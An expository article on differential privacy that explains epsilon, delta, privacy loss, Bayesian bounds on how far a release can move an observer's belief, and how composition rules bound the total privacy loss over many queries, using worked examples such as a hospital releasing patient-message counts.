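# Bayesian measures of privacy loss and worst-case differential privacy bounds: composed queries and the release of training-data statistics

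## What do epsilon and a Bayesian posterior each measure?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about a group of people while limiting what anyone can learn from them about a single member. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues set it out in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2016), the journal version of a 2006 conference paper. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, and NIST, the US standards institute, issued final guidelines for evaluating claims about it in March 2025. The owner of the data sets the strength of the protection in advance by choosing a number, epsilon (ε). But Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues observe in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) that epsilon can't be read directly as a risk of disclosure, so researchers have often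 turned to a Bayesian measure of how far the published statistics should move an observer's belief about a person.

The choice of measure matters to anyone who must account for the privacy lost over a long series of answers. Suppose a hospital network holds patient messages, and the developer of a medical language model wants to know what they contain. The developer asks how many messages mention a certain drug, how many come from patients over eighty, and how many meet both conditions, then keeps asking questions for months. The network releases only numbers, never the messages. Eventually a patient or a regulator will ask how much those numbers have revealed about any one person.

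*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes a working system of this general kind. Apple polls the devices of opted-in users on whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and each device returns a signal that is sometimes true and sometimes random. Apple uses the totals to learn which requests are popular and checks its models against them.

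### Mechanisms, neighbours and privacy units

It is hard to say how much an exact answer reveals about a person, because that depends on what the reader already knows. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a count of the 52-year-old women in a dataset. The count is 523 with the record of a woman named Jessie, and 522 if her record is swapped for a man's. A reader who has already identified the other 522 women can infer from the count of 523 that Jessie is a 52-year-old woman, while a reader who knows nothing about the other records learns almost nothing about her.

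Differential privacy avoids this by making the answer random. The owner runs a mechanism, a randomised procedure that computes an answer from data, usually by adding noise. The output 523 can now appear whether or not Jessie's record is in the data, and differential privacy compares the probability of 523 with her record to the probability without it.

The two datasets in such a comparison are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one privacy unit. Under the add-or-remove convention, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the replacement convention, both have the same size and one record has different contents. The Census Bureau uses replacement for the 2020 census because it had already published the exact population, 331,449,281, so the number of records was not secret. An epsilon quoted without its convention is ambiguous because a mechanism with a given epsilon under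 add-or-remove can have up to twice that epsilon under replacement, since replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another.

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one record for the guarantee. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) lists deployments where the unit is a user, a user's activity on one day, or a single action. For training text, it might be a document or a sequence of text. An epsilon of 1 per person per day permits a much larger loss over a month than an epsilon of 1 per person, and a guarantee per document protects someone who wrote forty documents less well than someone who wrote one.

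### Epsilon, delta and who adds the noise

A mechanism M satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D₁ and D₂ and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S).

The definition treats the data as fixed, so the probabilities come only from the mechanism's noise. Since D₁ and D₂ can be swapped, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The upper limit is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. To release a count under this rule, the owner can add noise of typical size 1/ε from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp symmetric peak and exponential tails. This is enough noise because one person changes a count by at most 1. A statistic that one person can change by more needs proportionately more noise.

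Normally distributed (Gaussian) noise fails the condition at any epsilon, because far out in the tails the ratio grows without limit. Approximate differential privacy makes room for it with a small additive slack, delta (δ):

P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ S) + δ.

δ weights each output that exceeds the ε cap by how far it exceeds it, so δ can be smaller than the probability that the cap fails. Kifer and colleagues warn that many people read δ as that probability. The blogger Ted gives an example in *The privacy loss random variable*, where a count receives Gaussian noise of variance 3 and ε is set at ln 3, which allows a ratio of 3. The ratio exceeds 3 about 5.4% of the time, but the mechanism satisfies the definition with a δ of only about 1.1%.

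Delta bounds the probability of an output that the neighbouring dataset could never have produced, and which therefore rules that dataset out. Most mechanisms used in practice have no such outputs, but the definition allows them. A mechanism that publishes one random record out of n satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it always exposes somebody's record. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, found that approximate differential privacy gives meaningful protection against a Bayesian observer when δ is smaller than about ε²/n. With a million records and ε = 1, that means a δ below about one in a million.

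Either definition can apply at two points in data collection. In the central model, a trusted owner holds the true records and adds noise to the answers, as the hospital would. In the local model, noise is added to each person's answer before the collector receives it, as on Apple's devices, so the collector never has the true values. The local definition compares single records instead of whole datasets. For any two values a person's record might have, the probabilities of a given answer must be within a factor of e^ε of each other. Pan (2023), in *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting*, gives the usual reasons for using the local model. People need not trust a curator, and an intruder who breaks into the collector's database finds only the noisy answers.

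### Privacy loss and Bayes' rule

Epsilon belongs to the mechanism, and the owner can state it before anyone has run a query. Once a particular output ω has appeared, it is possible to work out the ratio for that output alone. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the privacy loss:

L(ω) = ln [ P(M(D₁) = ω) / P(M(D₂) = ω) ].

The loss L is positive if ω is more likely under D₁, negative if it is more likely under D₂, and zero if it is equally likely under both. Pure differential privacy means that L is never below −ε or above ε.

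Privacy loss has a direct Bayesian meaning. Take an observer who has narrowed the possibilities to two datasets: D₁, in which the target's record has some sensitive property, and D₂, in which it does not. The observer's prior is the probability they give to D₁ before the release, and the posterior is the probability they give to it afterwards. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each dataset by the probability of ω under that dataset, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling cancels when one posterior probability is divided by the other, which leaves

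posterior odds = prior odds × e^L.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The privacy loss is how much the output changes the logarithm of the observer's odds, and ε is the most that any output could have changed it.

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, gives a simple example of how to calculate ε. A person asked a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On heads, they tell the truth. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, regardless of the truth. They therefore give the true answer 75% of the time and the false one 25%. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

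Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the true answer is yes. If the person says yes, the loss is +ln 3 and the odds triple from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, so the observer should still think no is three times as likely as yes to be the true answer. If the person says no, the loss is −ln 3 and the odds fall to 1:27, or about 3.6%. The observer expects the person to say yes 30% of the time, and the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 10%.

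Laplace noise has the same effect on a count, except that the loss can also take values in between. In Ted's example, the observer is undecided between 1,000 and 1,001 blue-eyed people in a dataset, the true count is 1,000, and ε is again ln 3. An output of 999 triples the observer's odds on the true count. An output of 1,000.5 leaves those odds unchanged, and an output of 1,003 cuts them to a third, which moves the observer's belief away from the truth.

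The posterior also depends on the observer's prior, so it cannot be calculated from epsilon alone. A yes in the coin-toss survey raises one observer's belief that the true answer is yes from 50% to 75%, and another's from 1% to just under 3%, but the privacy loss is ln 3 in both cases. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, extends randomised response to a choice among 3,790 emoji. At ε = ln 3, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time, and making 75% of answers true requires an ε of about 9.3. An observer who began with no idea which emoji a person would choose then ends at 75%, like the observer who began at even odds in the yes-or-no survey, although epsilon is more than eight times as large.

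### Why the definition has no prior

A posterior is closer than epsilon to what people want to know, but one practical obstacle to defining privacy with it is that the hospital cannot know who will read its answers, what they already believe, or what they will learn later from other sources. Kifer and colleagues suggest that even experts would disagree about what to assume about an attacker, and that many of their views would contradict each other. Epsilon depends only on the mechanism, so the data owner can set it as a matter of policy, and its guarantee holds whatever the reader knows. The guarantee also holds whatever the reader does with the output, because further computation on a noisy answer cannot raise the epsilon of the release.

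No informative release can limit the change from prior to posterior for every possible observer. Kasiviswanathan and Smith illustrate this with a health insurer that does not know smoking is linked to lung disease. When a study demonstrates the link, the insurer raises its premiums for smokers, including Alice. Its beliefs about her change a great deal, but they would have changed just as much if she had not taken part in the study. If this change counted as a privacy loss, protecting privacy would mean preventing the study from finding anything out. Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare the posterior the insurer reaches from the real data with the one it would have reached if a fixed default value had replaced Alice's record. Differential privacy keeps these two posteriors close together.

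The odds rule above compares a prior with a posterior, but avoids the difficulty by assuming a strong adversary, who knows every record except the target's. This adversary has nothing to learn about anyone else in the data, so any change in their belief must come from the target's own record. Kazan and colleagues make this assumption because it gives the clearest explanations. Another option is to assume that people's records are independent, but they point out that this may be unreasonable for data on a contagious disease.

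Epsilon is a worst-case bound on privacy loss. It covers every output the mechanism could produce, however improbable, every observer up to the strong adversary, and every pair of neighbouring datasets, including pairs that look nothing like the data the owner holds. As a single figure, it does not show how much the loss varies between people. If a mechanism reports only a noisy answer about Jessie's cancer status, its epsilon is the cap on Jessie's loss, although the loss for everyone else in the dataset is exactly zero.

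Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues (2019), in *Differential privacy with partial knowledge*, object that real attackers are usually far weaker than the strong adversary, and that guarding against such an adversary reduces accuracy for no good reason. Cyffers replies in effect that a measure of privacy based on the attacks known today is unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops. Cyffers's argument is stronger for a promise made in advance, because the owner cannot check who will see the answers. The position changes somewhat once the answers are released. The owner still cannot know who the observers are, but does know the outputs, and can calculate the privacy loss from them for any pair of datasets without guessing a prior.

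For a single coin-toss question, the cap equals the size of the actual loss, because either answer shifts the observer's log-odds by the full ln 3 in one direction or the other. When the owner answers several questions from the same data, the caps add up to a budget, and asking the same person the same question twice uses 2 ln 3 of it. The losses also add, but with their signs, so a yes followed by a no gives a total loss of zero and leaves the observer's odds where they started.

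## How far can a release with a given epsilon move an observer's belief?

Epsilon caps the change in the logarithm of an observer's odds, but a patient or a regulator is more likely to think in probabilities. An observer who sees a 10% chance that a patient takes a certain drug may raise that estimate after the hospital publishes its count. The most it can rise depends on the initial 10% and on epsilon, but not on how the mechanism works. Some limits hold whatever the observer believed beforehand.

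### From odds to probabilities

Take a strong adversary, who knows every other patient's record and gives the claim a prior probability p. The prior odds are p/(1 − p), and an output with privacy loss L multiplies them by e^L. Converting the new odds back into a probability gives

posterior = p / (p + (1 − p)e^−L).

A larger L always means a larger posterior. Under pure ε-differential privacy, L lies between −ε and ε, so the posterior lies between

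p / (p + (1 − p)e^ε) and p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

Some mechanisms can move an observer's belief to either end of this range. In the coin-toss survey, the observer who began at 10% ended exactly at the upper limit after a yes and at the lower limit after a no.

An owner who does not want to guess the prior p can instead limit the ratio of posterior to prior. Dividing the upper limit on the posterior by p gives 1/(p + (1 − p)e^−ε). The denominator is a weighted average of 1 and e^−ε, so it is at least e^−ε, and the ratio is at most e^ε. By the same argument with the sign of ε reversed, the ratio is at least e^−ε. An observer's probability can grow by nearly the full factor of e^ε only if they began almost certain that the claim was false. An observer who began at 50% can at most double their probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

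The owner can also limit the difference between posterior and prior. Kazan and colleagues find the worst case with calculus: the largest possible rise occurs at p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). An observer with this prior has log-odds of −ε/2, and a loss of ε takes them to +ε/2, as far above even odds as they were below. The posterior is then 1 − p, and the rise is

(e^(ε/2) − 1) / (e^(ε/2) + 1).

Whatever the prior, no observer's probability can rise or fall by more than this.

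| ε | Posterior from a prior of 50% | Posterior from a prior of 1% | Largest ratio, any prior | Largest change, any prior | Prior with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% to 52.5% | 0.91% to 1.10% | 1.11 | 2.5 points | 48.8% |
| 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 0.37% to 2.7% | 2.72 | 24.5 points | 37.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% to 95.3% | 0.05% to 16.9% | 20.1 | 63.5 points | 18.2% |
| 10 | 0.005% to 99.995% | under 0.0001% to 99.6% | 22,026 | 98.7 points | 0.7% |

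At ε = 0.1, the release can hardly change an observer's belief. At ε = 1, an undecided but well-informed observer can become 73% sure. At ε = 10, the guarantee rules out almost nothing, since an observer can go from 1% to 99.6% sure.

The difference bound can also be used to choose epsilon. If no observer's probability may move by more than d, ε must be at most 2 ln[(1 + d)/(1 − d)]. Kazan and colleagues imagine a government agency that publishes monthly statistics about the use of a restricted database. The agency doesn't want anyone to become more than 20 percentage points surer, over a year, that a particular person has access, so its total epsilon for the year can be at most 0.81.

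### The converse

Kazan and colleagues prove that under pure differential privacy, the bounds also imply the guarantee. If the posterior stays within its limits for every dataset, every target and every prior, whether or not the target's record is in the data, then the mechanism satisfies ε-differential privacy.

Once the prior is fixed, each posterior corresponds to exactly one privacy loss L, so a mechanism that always keeps the posterior within its allowed range can never produce a loss beyond ±ε. The ratio bound implies the same thing, because the ratio approaches e^L as the prior shrinks towards zero. The difference bound rules out losses above ε when applied at the prior 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), and losses below −ε when applied at the prior 1/(1 + e^(−ε/2)).

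A regulator could require that no observer who starts at 50%, however well informed, finishes above 73.1% or below 26.9%. If the rule applied to every person and every possible dataset, it would be equivalent to requiring ε = 1. Epsilon therefore remains a worst-case figure when it is translated into posteriors. When a Bayesian analysis finds a smaller disclosure than epsilon suggests, it must be using further information or assumptions, such as the outputs that actually appeared or an observer who knows less.

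### Approximate differential privacy and the chance of a larger change

Kazan and colleagues illustrate the approximate guarantee with a workplace survey. Employees say whether they feel adequately supported by their manager, and the manager sees only noisy totals. The worst case for an employee who answers no is a manager who knows that everyone else answered yes. The company announces that ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^−7. If δ were zero, a manager who began 50% sure that the employee had answered no would always end between 47.5% and 52.5%. With the stated δ, the definition does not guarantee that the probability of ending outside this range is at most one in ten million.

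To see why, let B be the set of outputs whose probability ratio exceeds e^ε. Applying the definition to B gives

P(M(D₁) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ B) + δ.

The left-hand side is the chance that the cap fails. It can exceed δ by as much as e^ε × P(M(D₂) ∈ B), which is usually above zero because M(D₂) can also fall in B. In the earlier example of a count with Gaussian noise, the chance of failure was about five times δ.

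Kifer and colleagues describe an interpretation, due to the computer scientists Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, in which δ does bound a probability. An output whose ratio r exceeds e^ε is randomly labeled bad with probability 1 − e^ε/r, and no other output is labeled bad. The overall probability of a bad output is at most δ. The chance of being labeled bad rises from near 0 for an output whose ratio barely exceeds e^ε to 1 for an output that rules out D₂. Kifer and colleagues consider this interpretation too complicated to explain to policymakers.

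Probabilistic differential privacy is the simpler guarantee that people tend to have in mind, in which the loss stays within ±ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It is rarely used in practice because the guarantee can get worse when someone discards part of the output. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, Jessie has cancer, and a mechanism reports her status twice, each time telling the truth with probability 75%. Both reports say yes 56% of the time, giving a loss of 2 ln 3, and otherwise the loss is zero or negative. If an analyst discards the second report, the remaining one says yes 75% of the time, giving a loss of ln 3. The chance of a loss above 0.5, for example, rises from 56% to 75%, although discarding a report cannot reveal anything.

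The approximate guarantee does imply a statement of this simpler kind, but with a somewhat larger cap ε′ and a larger failure probability δ′. For any δ′ above δ, Kazan and colleagues show that the loss stays within ±ε′ with probability at least 1 − δ′, where

ε′ = ln[(δ′e^ε + δ) / (δ′ − δ)].

Sørensen and colleagues prove this by considering the outputs that are more than e^ε′ times as likely under D₁ as under D₂. Substituting this inequality into the definition shows that D₁ produces these outputs with probability at most δ/(1 − e^(ε−ε′)). Outputs that are more than e^ε′ times as likely under D₂ as under D₁ add at most e^−ε′ times that bound. Setting the total equal to δ′ and solving for ε′ gives the formula.

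For the workplace survey, a δ′ of 1% gives an ε′ of 0.10002, so the manager's belief stays between 47.5% and 52.5% with a probability of at least 99%. This allows up to a 1% chance that the belief falls outside that range, which is a much weaker assurance than a chance of one in ten million. Kazan and colleagues suggest a δ′ of 1% or 5% by analogy with the false-positive rates that statisticians usually accept.

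The owner of a large dataset may want a smaller δ′, because the bound can fail separately for each person. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, a δ′ of 1% gives an ε′ of 1.0001, but allows an average of up to 10,000 failures among a million people. Raising ε′ to 1.14 lowers that limit to 10. Making δ′ only twice as large as δ raises ε′ to 1.86.

Kazan and colleagues use the add-or-remove convention. Sørensen and colleagues prove ratio bounds of the same form for the replacement convention, where the failure probability is harder to control. In their setting, the dataset holds m people from a known population of n, and the adversary knows all but one of the m. If the target isn't the missing member, someone else is, and each possible substitute makes a different neighbouring dataset. The bound is guaranteed only where the cap holds for all these neighbours at once. The simplest limit on the chance of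 failure is therefore n − m times the chance for a single pair of neighbouring datasets, which may be useless for a large population.

For Gaussian noise, Sørensen and colleagues calculate a sharper limit and compare it with simulations. They drew 1,000 datasets from a population of 100 and added noise to each a million times. With 90 people in the dataset, the ratio bound failed about a hundred times less often than the limit allowed. This gap disappeared when the dataset held 99 people and only one substitute remained, so the gap depends on the adversary having several candidates left. They tested only values of δ of about 0.08 and above, far larger than those real deployments use, because simulating rarer failures would have taken too much computing power.

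### Separating a person's record from general knowledge

All these bounds describe an adversary who knows everyone else's record. Observers who know less can also learn about people in general, as the health insurer did from the study of smoking, and this may change what they believe about the target. Kifer and colleagues count an inference as a breach only if the person's own data caused it.

Researchers can isolate that causal part in three ways. One, used in the bounds above, is to assume a strong adversary. This approach requires no assumption about how records are related.

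Another approach is to assume that people's records are independent, so that learning about other people's records reveals nothing about the target's. The prior is then still a fair baseline, however little the observer knows about the other records. Kazan and colleagues cite proofs that pure differential privacy limits the ratio of posterior to prior in this setting too.

The remaining approach compares two posteriors with each other instead of comparing a posterior with the prior, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith did for Alice. Kifer and colleagues show that if an attacker knows everything except whether Jessie has cancer, the attacker's odds of guessing correctly are at most e^ε times what they would be if a fixed record had replaced hers. For observers with other beliefs about the data, the factor can be as high as e^(2ε), because her record can change the probability of the output by a factor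 of e^ε if the claim about her is true and by another factor of e^ε in the opposite direction if it is false.

Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance that Jessie, a smoker, will develop lung cancer. A study with ε = 0.1 then publishes results that would have raised this estimate to 20% even if her record had been replaced. With her real record in the data, the posterior must lie between 17% and 23%. Most of the increase comes from what the study showed about smokers in general, and her own record accounts for at most about three points in either direction. If we compared the posterior with the 5% prior instead, we would attribute the whole increase to the release.

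This comparison is problematic because nobody ever sees the imagined posterior. Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, note that most earlier work compared two posteriors, but that comparisons with the prior have been gaining attention. Comparing with the prior avoids imagined worlds and fits better with older research on disclosure risk.

Bailie and Gong also bound the change from prior to posterior under pure differential privacy without assuming that the observer knows the other records or that the records are independent. Let d be the largest number of records by which two datasets that the observer considers possible can differ. The posterior probability of any claim, about one person or the whole population, then lies between e^(−εd) and e^(εd) times the prior. If the observer knows every record but one, d is 1 and the limit is the usual factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, the limit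 is a factor of about 2.7 with ten unknown records and about 22,000 with a hundred, which barely constrains the posterior.

This limit cannot be tightened without further assumptions about the mechanism, the data or the prior. Bailie and Gong show this with a count of yes-or-no answers from n people, released with Laplace noise. Their observer is almost certain that everyone answered no and considers only one alternative, that everyone answered yes. Any output above n multiplies the probability of that alternative by almost the full e^(εn).

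Most beliefs move much less than this. Bailie and Gong also simulated a noisy count with ε = 1, where the limit allows the observer's probabilities to rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7. In ten releases, the posteriors stayed close to the prior because the noise was larger than the whole range of the count.

The same mathematics also limits what honest analysts can learn. With ten unknown records and ε = 0.1, a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect a real effect at most 13.6% of the time. The hospital can't apply such a limit to someone prying into a patient's record without also applying it to the developer who wants to know what patients write about.

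### Relative and absolute risk

Few people would worry if an observer's probability rose tenfold from 0.01% to 0.1%. Many more would worry about a rise from 50% to 73%, which is a ratio of less than 1.5. Hotz, Bollinger and colleagues criticized differential privacy on these grounds in *Balancing Data Privacy and Usability in the Federal Statistical System* (2022). As Kazan and colleagues report the argument, differential privacy is defined in terms of relative risk, while people care about absolute risk. Even a small increase matters to someone whose information is already likely to come out, and a large relative increase hardly matters if disclosure remains unlikely.

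Kazan and colleagues use the difference bound to show that an owner who chooses an epsilon to limit the ratio also limits the change in an observer's belief in percentage points. A mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with that epsilon exactly when it meets the difference bound for every prior.

The choice of measure still affects which observer looks most dangerous. Kazan and colleagues consider a technology company that serves 10% of the population. The company reports ε = 1.8 and δ = 10^−5, and an observer wants to know whether a certain person is a user. The following limits hold with at least 95% probability.

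| Prior | Highest posterior | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4.0 |
| 29% | 71% | 42 points | 2.5 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 points | 1.7 |

The difference between an observer's probabilities before and after the release can be largest for someone who starts at 29%. The ratio can be largest for someone who starts near zero, whose probability can grow about sixfold and still be tiny. The difference is probably the more useful measure for a rare disease, since most observers will start from a very low probability.

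The difference bound answers only part of the objection, because it limits the change in a probability but not the level it reaches. It also treats a rise from 5% to 10% the same as a rise from 90% to 95%, although Hotz and colleagues argue that people care more about the second. At ε = 1, an observer who was 90% sure can become 96% sure, a rise of six points that removes more than half of the remaining doubt. An owner who wants to limit the final level has to assume something about the prior.

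Sørensen and colleagues argue that the change in an observer's belief is more informative than the posterior itself for a data owner deciding whether to publish, because a release that barely alters anyone's belief adds barely any risk. This standard is reasonable for the hospital, which controls only what its own release adds. A patient whom an observer already strongly suspects of having a disease may still care more about the posterior.

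## Why do composed queries usually reveal less than the summed epsilon?

If the hospital answers 100 questions from the same records with ε = 0.1 each, the epsilons sum to 10. Under that bound, an observer who began undecided about a patient could end up 99.995% sure. In practice, the observer will usually be far less certain after seeing the answers, for three reasons.

One reason is accounting slack. The rules for combining guarantees, or for converting one type into another, can produce a weaker guarantee than the mechanism satisfies. A better calculation then lowers the reported total without changing the answers. Su, Su and Wang (2026), in *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, found such slack in the 2020 US census, where exact accounting would have allowed 15% to 25% less noise variance.

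Another reason is that a guarantee covers every output the mechanism could produce, including some that will almost certainly never appear. Even an exact epsilon can therefore be much larger than the loss from the answers the owner gave. Assessing this gap requires examining those answers, for example by computing the realised privacy loss, which is the largest log-ratio they support over all possible values of the protected record.

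The guarantee also has to hold for the worst possible dataset and the strong adversary, but the real data may contain nobody whose record affects all the answers, and real observers may know much less. Researchers can test the effect of both differences by attacking trained models and varying the data and the attacker's knowledge. If an attack fails on ordinary data, the summed epsilon can still be a correct worst-case bound.

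### When the sum is exact

The simplest rule, basic composition, adds the epsilons. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives a short proof. If each answer has its own independent noise, the probability of a whole list of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio between two neighbouring datasets is then a product too, and each factor is at most e^(ε_j), so k answers together satisfy

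ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

Under approximate differential privacy, the deltas add as well.

The rule assumes only that each mechanism meets its guarantee and that their noise is independent. Steinke illustrates why independence matters with an employer that pays for health care. The employer may receive a count of staff in prenatal care, and can compare the count before and after a new employee joins. Independent noise on each count hides the difference. If both counts had the same noise, subtracting one from the other would remove it and reveal whether the new employee is in prenatal care.

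The total also depends on which answers the owner includes. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of systems that look up documents before a language model answers, concludes that a reported epsilon means little unless the protected unit, the accounting scope and the release boundary are also reported. If the hospital reports a separate total for each developer, a patient's privacy loss can exceed either total when an observer sees two developers' answers.

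For pure differential privacy, no rule based on the epsilons alone can improve on the sum. Steinke shows this with k counts, each with Laplace noise, and a person whose record raises every count by 1. If all k noisy answers land above the true counts, each ratio takes its largest possible value and the total loss equals the sum. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) note in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that the same holds for approximate differential privacy, unless the owner accepts a total δ larger than the sum of the separate deltas.

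Each noisy answer has an even chance of landing above the true count, so all k answers do so with probability 2^−k. For 100 counts, that is less than one in 10^30, but the pure differential privacy bound must still hold for such outputs.

The sum overstates the worst-case privacy loss if no record can affect every answer. Suppose a hospital counts its patients in ten separate age bands, with ε = 0.1 for each count. Adding or removing a patient changes only one count, so the total is 0.1 instead of 1. Replacing a patient can change two counts, which gives a total of 0.2.

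### One question asked 100 times

Randomised response makes it easy to compare the summed epsilon with a typical loss. Suppose a person answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times at ε = 0.1, with fresh randomness each time. Each answer is true with probability e^0.1/(1 + e^0.1), or about 52.5%. A true answer gives a loss of +0.1 and a false answer a loss of −0.1, where a positive loss is evidence for the truth and a negative loss is evidence against it.

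The loss reaches its maximum of 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about one in 10^28. On average, 52.5 answers are true and 47.5 are false, so the mean loss is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. An observer who starts at 50% confidence ends at about 62% if the loss is 0.5, compared with 99.995% if it is 10.

The outcome varies widely around that mean. About 27% of the time, false answers outnumber true ones and the observer's belief moves away from the truth. About 2% of the time, the loss exceeds 2.5 and the observer ends up more than 92% sure of the truth.

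Steinke proves that a similar pattern holds for every mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy. The loss from k answers has a mean of at most kε²/2 and a variance of at most kε². The mean can't be close to the cap of kε when ε is small, because output probabilities must sum to one under both datasets. If every output were e^ε times as likely under D₁ as under D₂, the probabilities under D₁ would sum to e^ε, which is more than one. Some outputs must therefore be less likely under D₁, and these produce negative losses that offset the positive ones.

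The difference between the summed epsilon and the typical loss depends heavily on how the owner divides the budget among the queries. The following figures are for repeated randomised response with a total epsilon of 10.

| Number of answers | ε for each | Mean loss | Posterior at the mean loss, from 50% | Chance that the loss reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 | 99.995% | 99.995% |
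| 10 | 1 | 4.6 | 99.0% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 62% | about 1 in 10^28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 51% | about 1 in 10^299 |

With a few answers at a high epsilon, the summed epsilon is close to what an observer will learn. Many answers at a low epsilon can also reveal a secret eventually, because the mean loss grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. At ε = 0.1, the mean loss after 1,000 answers is about 5, which would raise an observer's confidence from 50% to 99.3%.

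### Advanced composition and zCDP

Since the largest losses are so improbable, an owner who accepts a small δ can often state a much smaller epsilon. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a theorem of this kind in 2010, now known as advanced composition. In Steinke's version, k mechanisms that each satisfy pure differential privacy together satisfy approximate differential privacy with

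ε_total = ½(ε₁² + … + ε_k²) + √[2 ln(1/δ) × (ε₁² + … + ε_k²)]

for any δ above zero. The first term is a limit on the mean loss, and the square root allows for variation around it. For the 100 answers at ε = 0.1, a δ of one in a million gives a total of about 5.8 instead of 10.

With these values of ε and δ, advanced composition gives a larger total than basic composition for the first 30 answers and a smaller one from the 31st onwards. The owner can report whichever total is smaller.

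The choice of composition rule affects how accurate the answers can be. Suppose the hospital wants to release 100 counts with a total ε of 1. Under basic composition, it has to add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 141 to each count. If it accepts a δ of one in a million, Steinke's formulas reduce this to about 76 for Laplace noise, or 54 for Gaussian noise.

Over a long series of k queries, the noise needed for each answer grows in proportion to k under basic composition, but only to √k under advanced composition. Steinke also proves that no differentially private method can generally avoid error that grows with √k, at least until the error is large enough to make the answers useless. Even better accounting can therefore reduce the noise by a constant factor, but it can't make an unlimited number of accurate answers private.

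Steinke derives advanced composition from zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). The total loss is a sum of many small random terms, so the central limit theorem suggests that it should be roughly normal. But the error in that approximation shrinks only in proportion to 1/√k, which is far too slow for a δ of one in a million. A mechanism satisfies zCDP with parameter ρ if, for all neighbouring datasets and every t ≥ 0,

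E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t + 1)ρ),

where E is the average over the mechanism's outputs on D₁. A normally distributed loss with mean ρ and variance 2ρ meets this limit exactly. The condition thus makes very large losses rare without requiring the loss to be normal.

The parameter ρ adds across queries. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) for a statistic that one person can change by at most Δ, and any mechanism with pure ε-differential privacy has a ρ of at most ε²/2. The owner adds these values and then converts the total into an epsilon with

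ε = ρ + 2√[ρ ln(1/δ)].

For the 100 answers, ρ is 0.5 and the conversion gives the same 5.8 as before. Steinke also provides a more careful conversion, which lowers the total to about 5.2. The mechanism and the value of ρ are unchanged, so the difference comes only from looseness in the first conversion.

### The best total from the epsilons alone

Kairouz and colleagues found the exact limit on the combined loss when the owner knows only each mechanism's guarantee. They proved that randomised response is the worst case. For any two neighbouring datasets, someone who has only a randomised response about which one is real can use it to simulate the output of any other mechanism with the same epsilon. Processing a response can't increase the loss, so no series of k mechanisms can cause a greater loss than k randomised responses.

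If every answer has the same pure epsilon, the smallest δ for a chosen ε_total is

δ = Σ C(k, ℓ) × max[0, e^(ℓε) − e^(ε_total + (k − ℓ)ε)] / (1 + e^ε)^k.

The sum runs over ℓ, the number of true responses, from 0 to k, and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose which ones are true. For the 100 answers and a δ of one in a million, the smallest ε_total is about 4.8.

| Method for 100 answers at ε = 0.1 | Total ε | δ |
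|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 0 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 theorem | 6.3 | 10^−6 |
| Advanced composition, Steinke's version | 5.8 | 10^−6 |
| zCDP with the more careful conversion | 5.2 | 10^−6 |
| Optimal composition | 4.8 | 10^−6 |

The optimal total has no slack for the repeated coin-toss question, but it is still almost ten times the mean loss of 0.5, because with a δ of one in a million the guarantee must cover losses that almost never happen. In at least 99% of cases, the actual loss would be no more than 2.8.

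Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, extended the result to answers with different epsilons. The exact calculation then has to consider every subset of the answers, and they proved that it belongs to a class of counting problems with no known efficient method. They also provided a fast approximation that can be as accurate as the owner wants. They found that when all the epsilons are equal, optimal composition gives a total 30% to 40% smaller than the 2010 theorem does.

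These rules also apply when the analyst chooses questions after seeing earlier answers. Kairouz and colleagues assume an adversary who sees each answer before choosing the next query, mechanism and pair of neighbouring datasets. Each answer must still use independent noise and meet the privacy guarantee assumed for it in the calculation.

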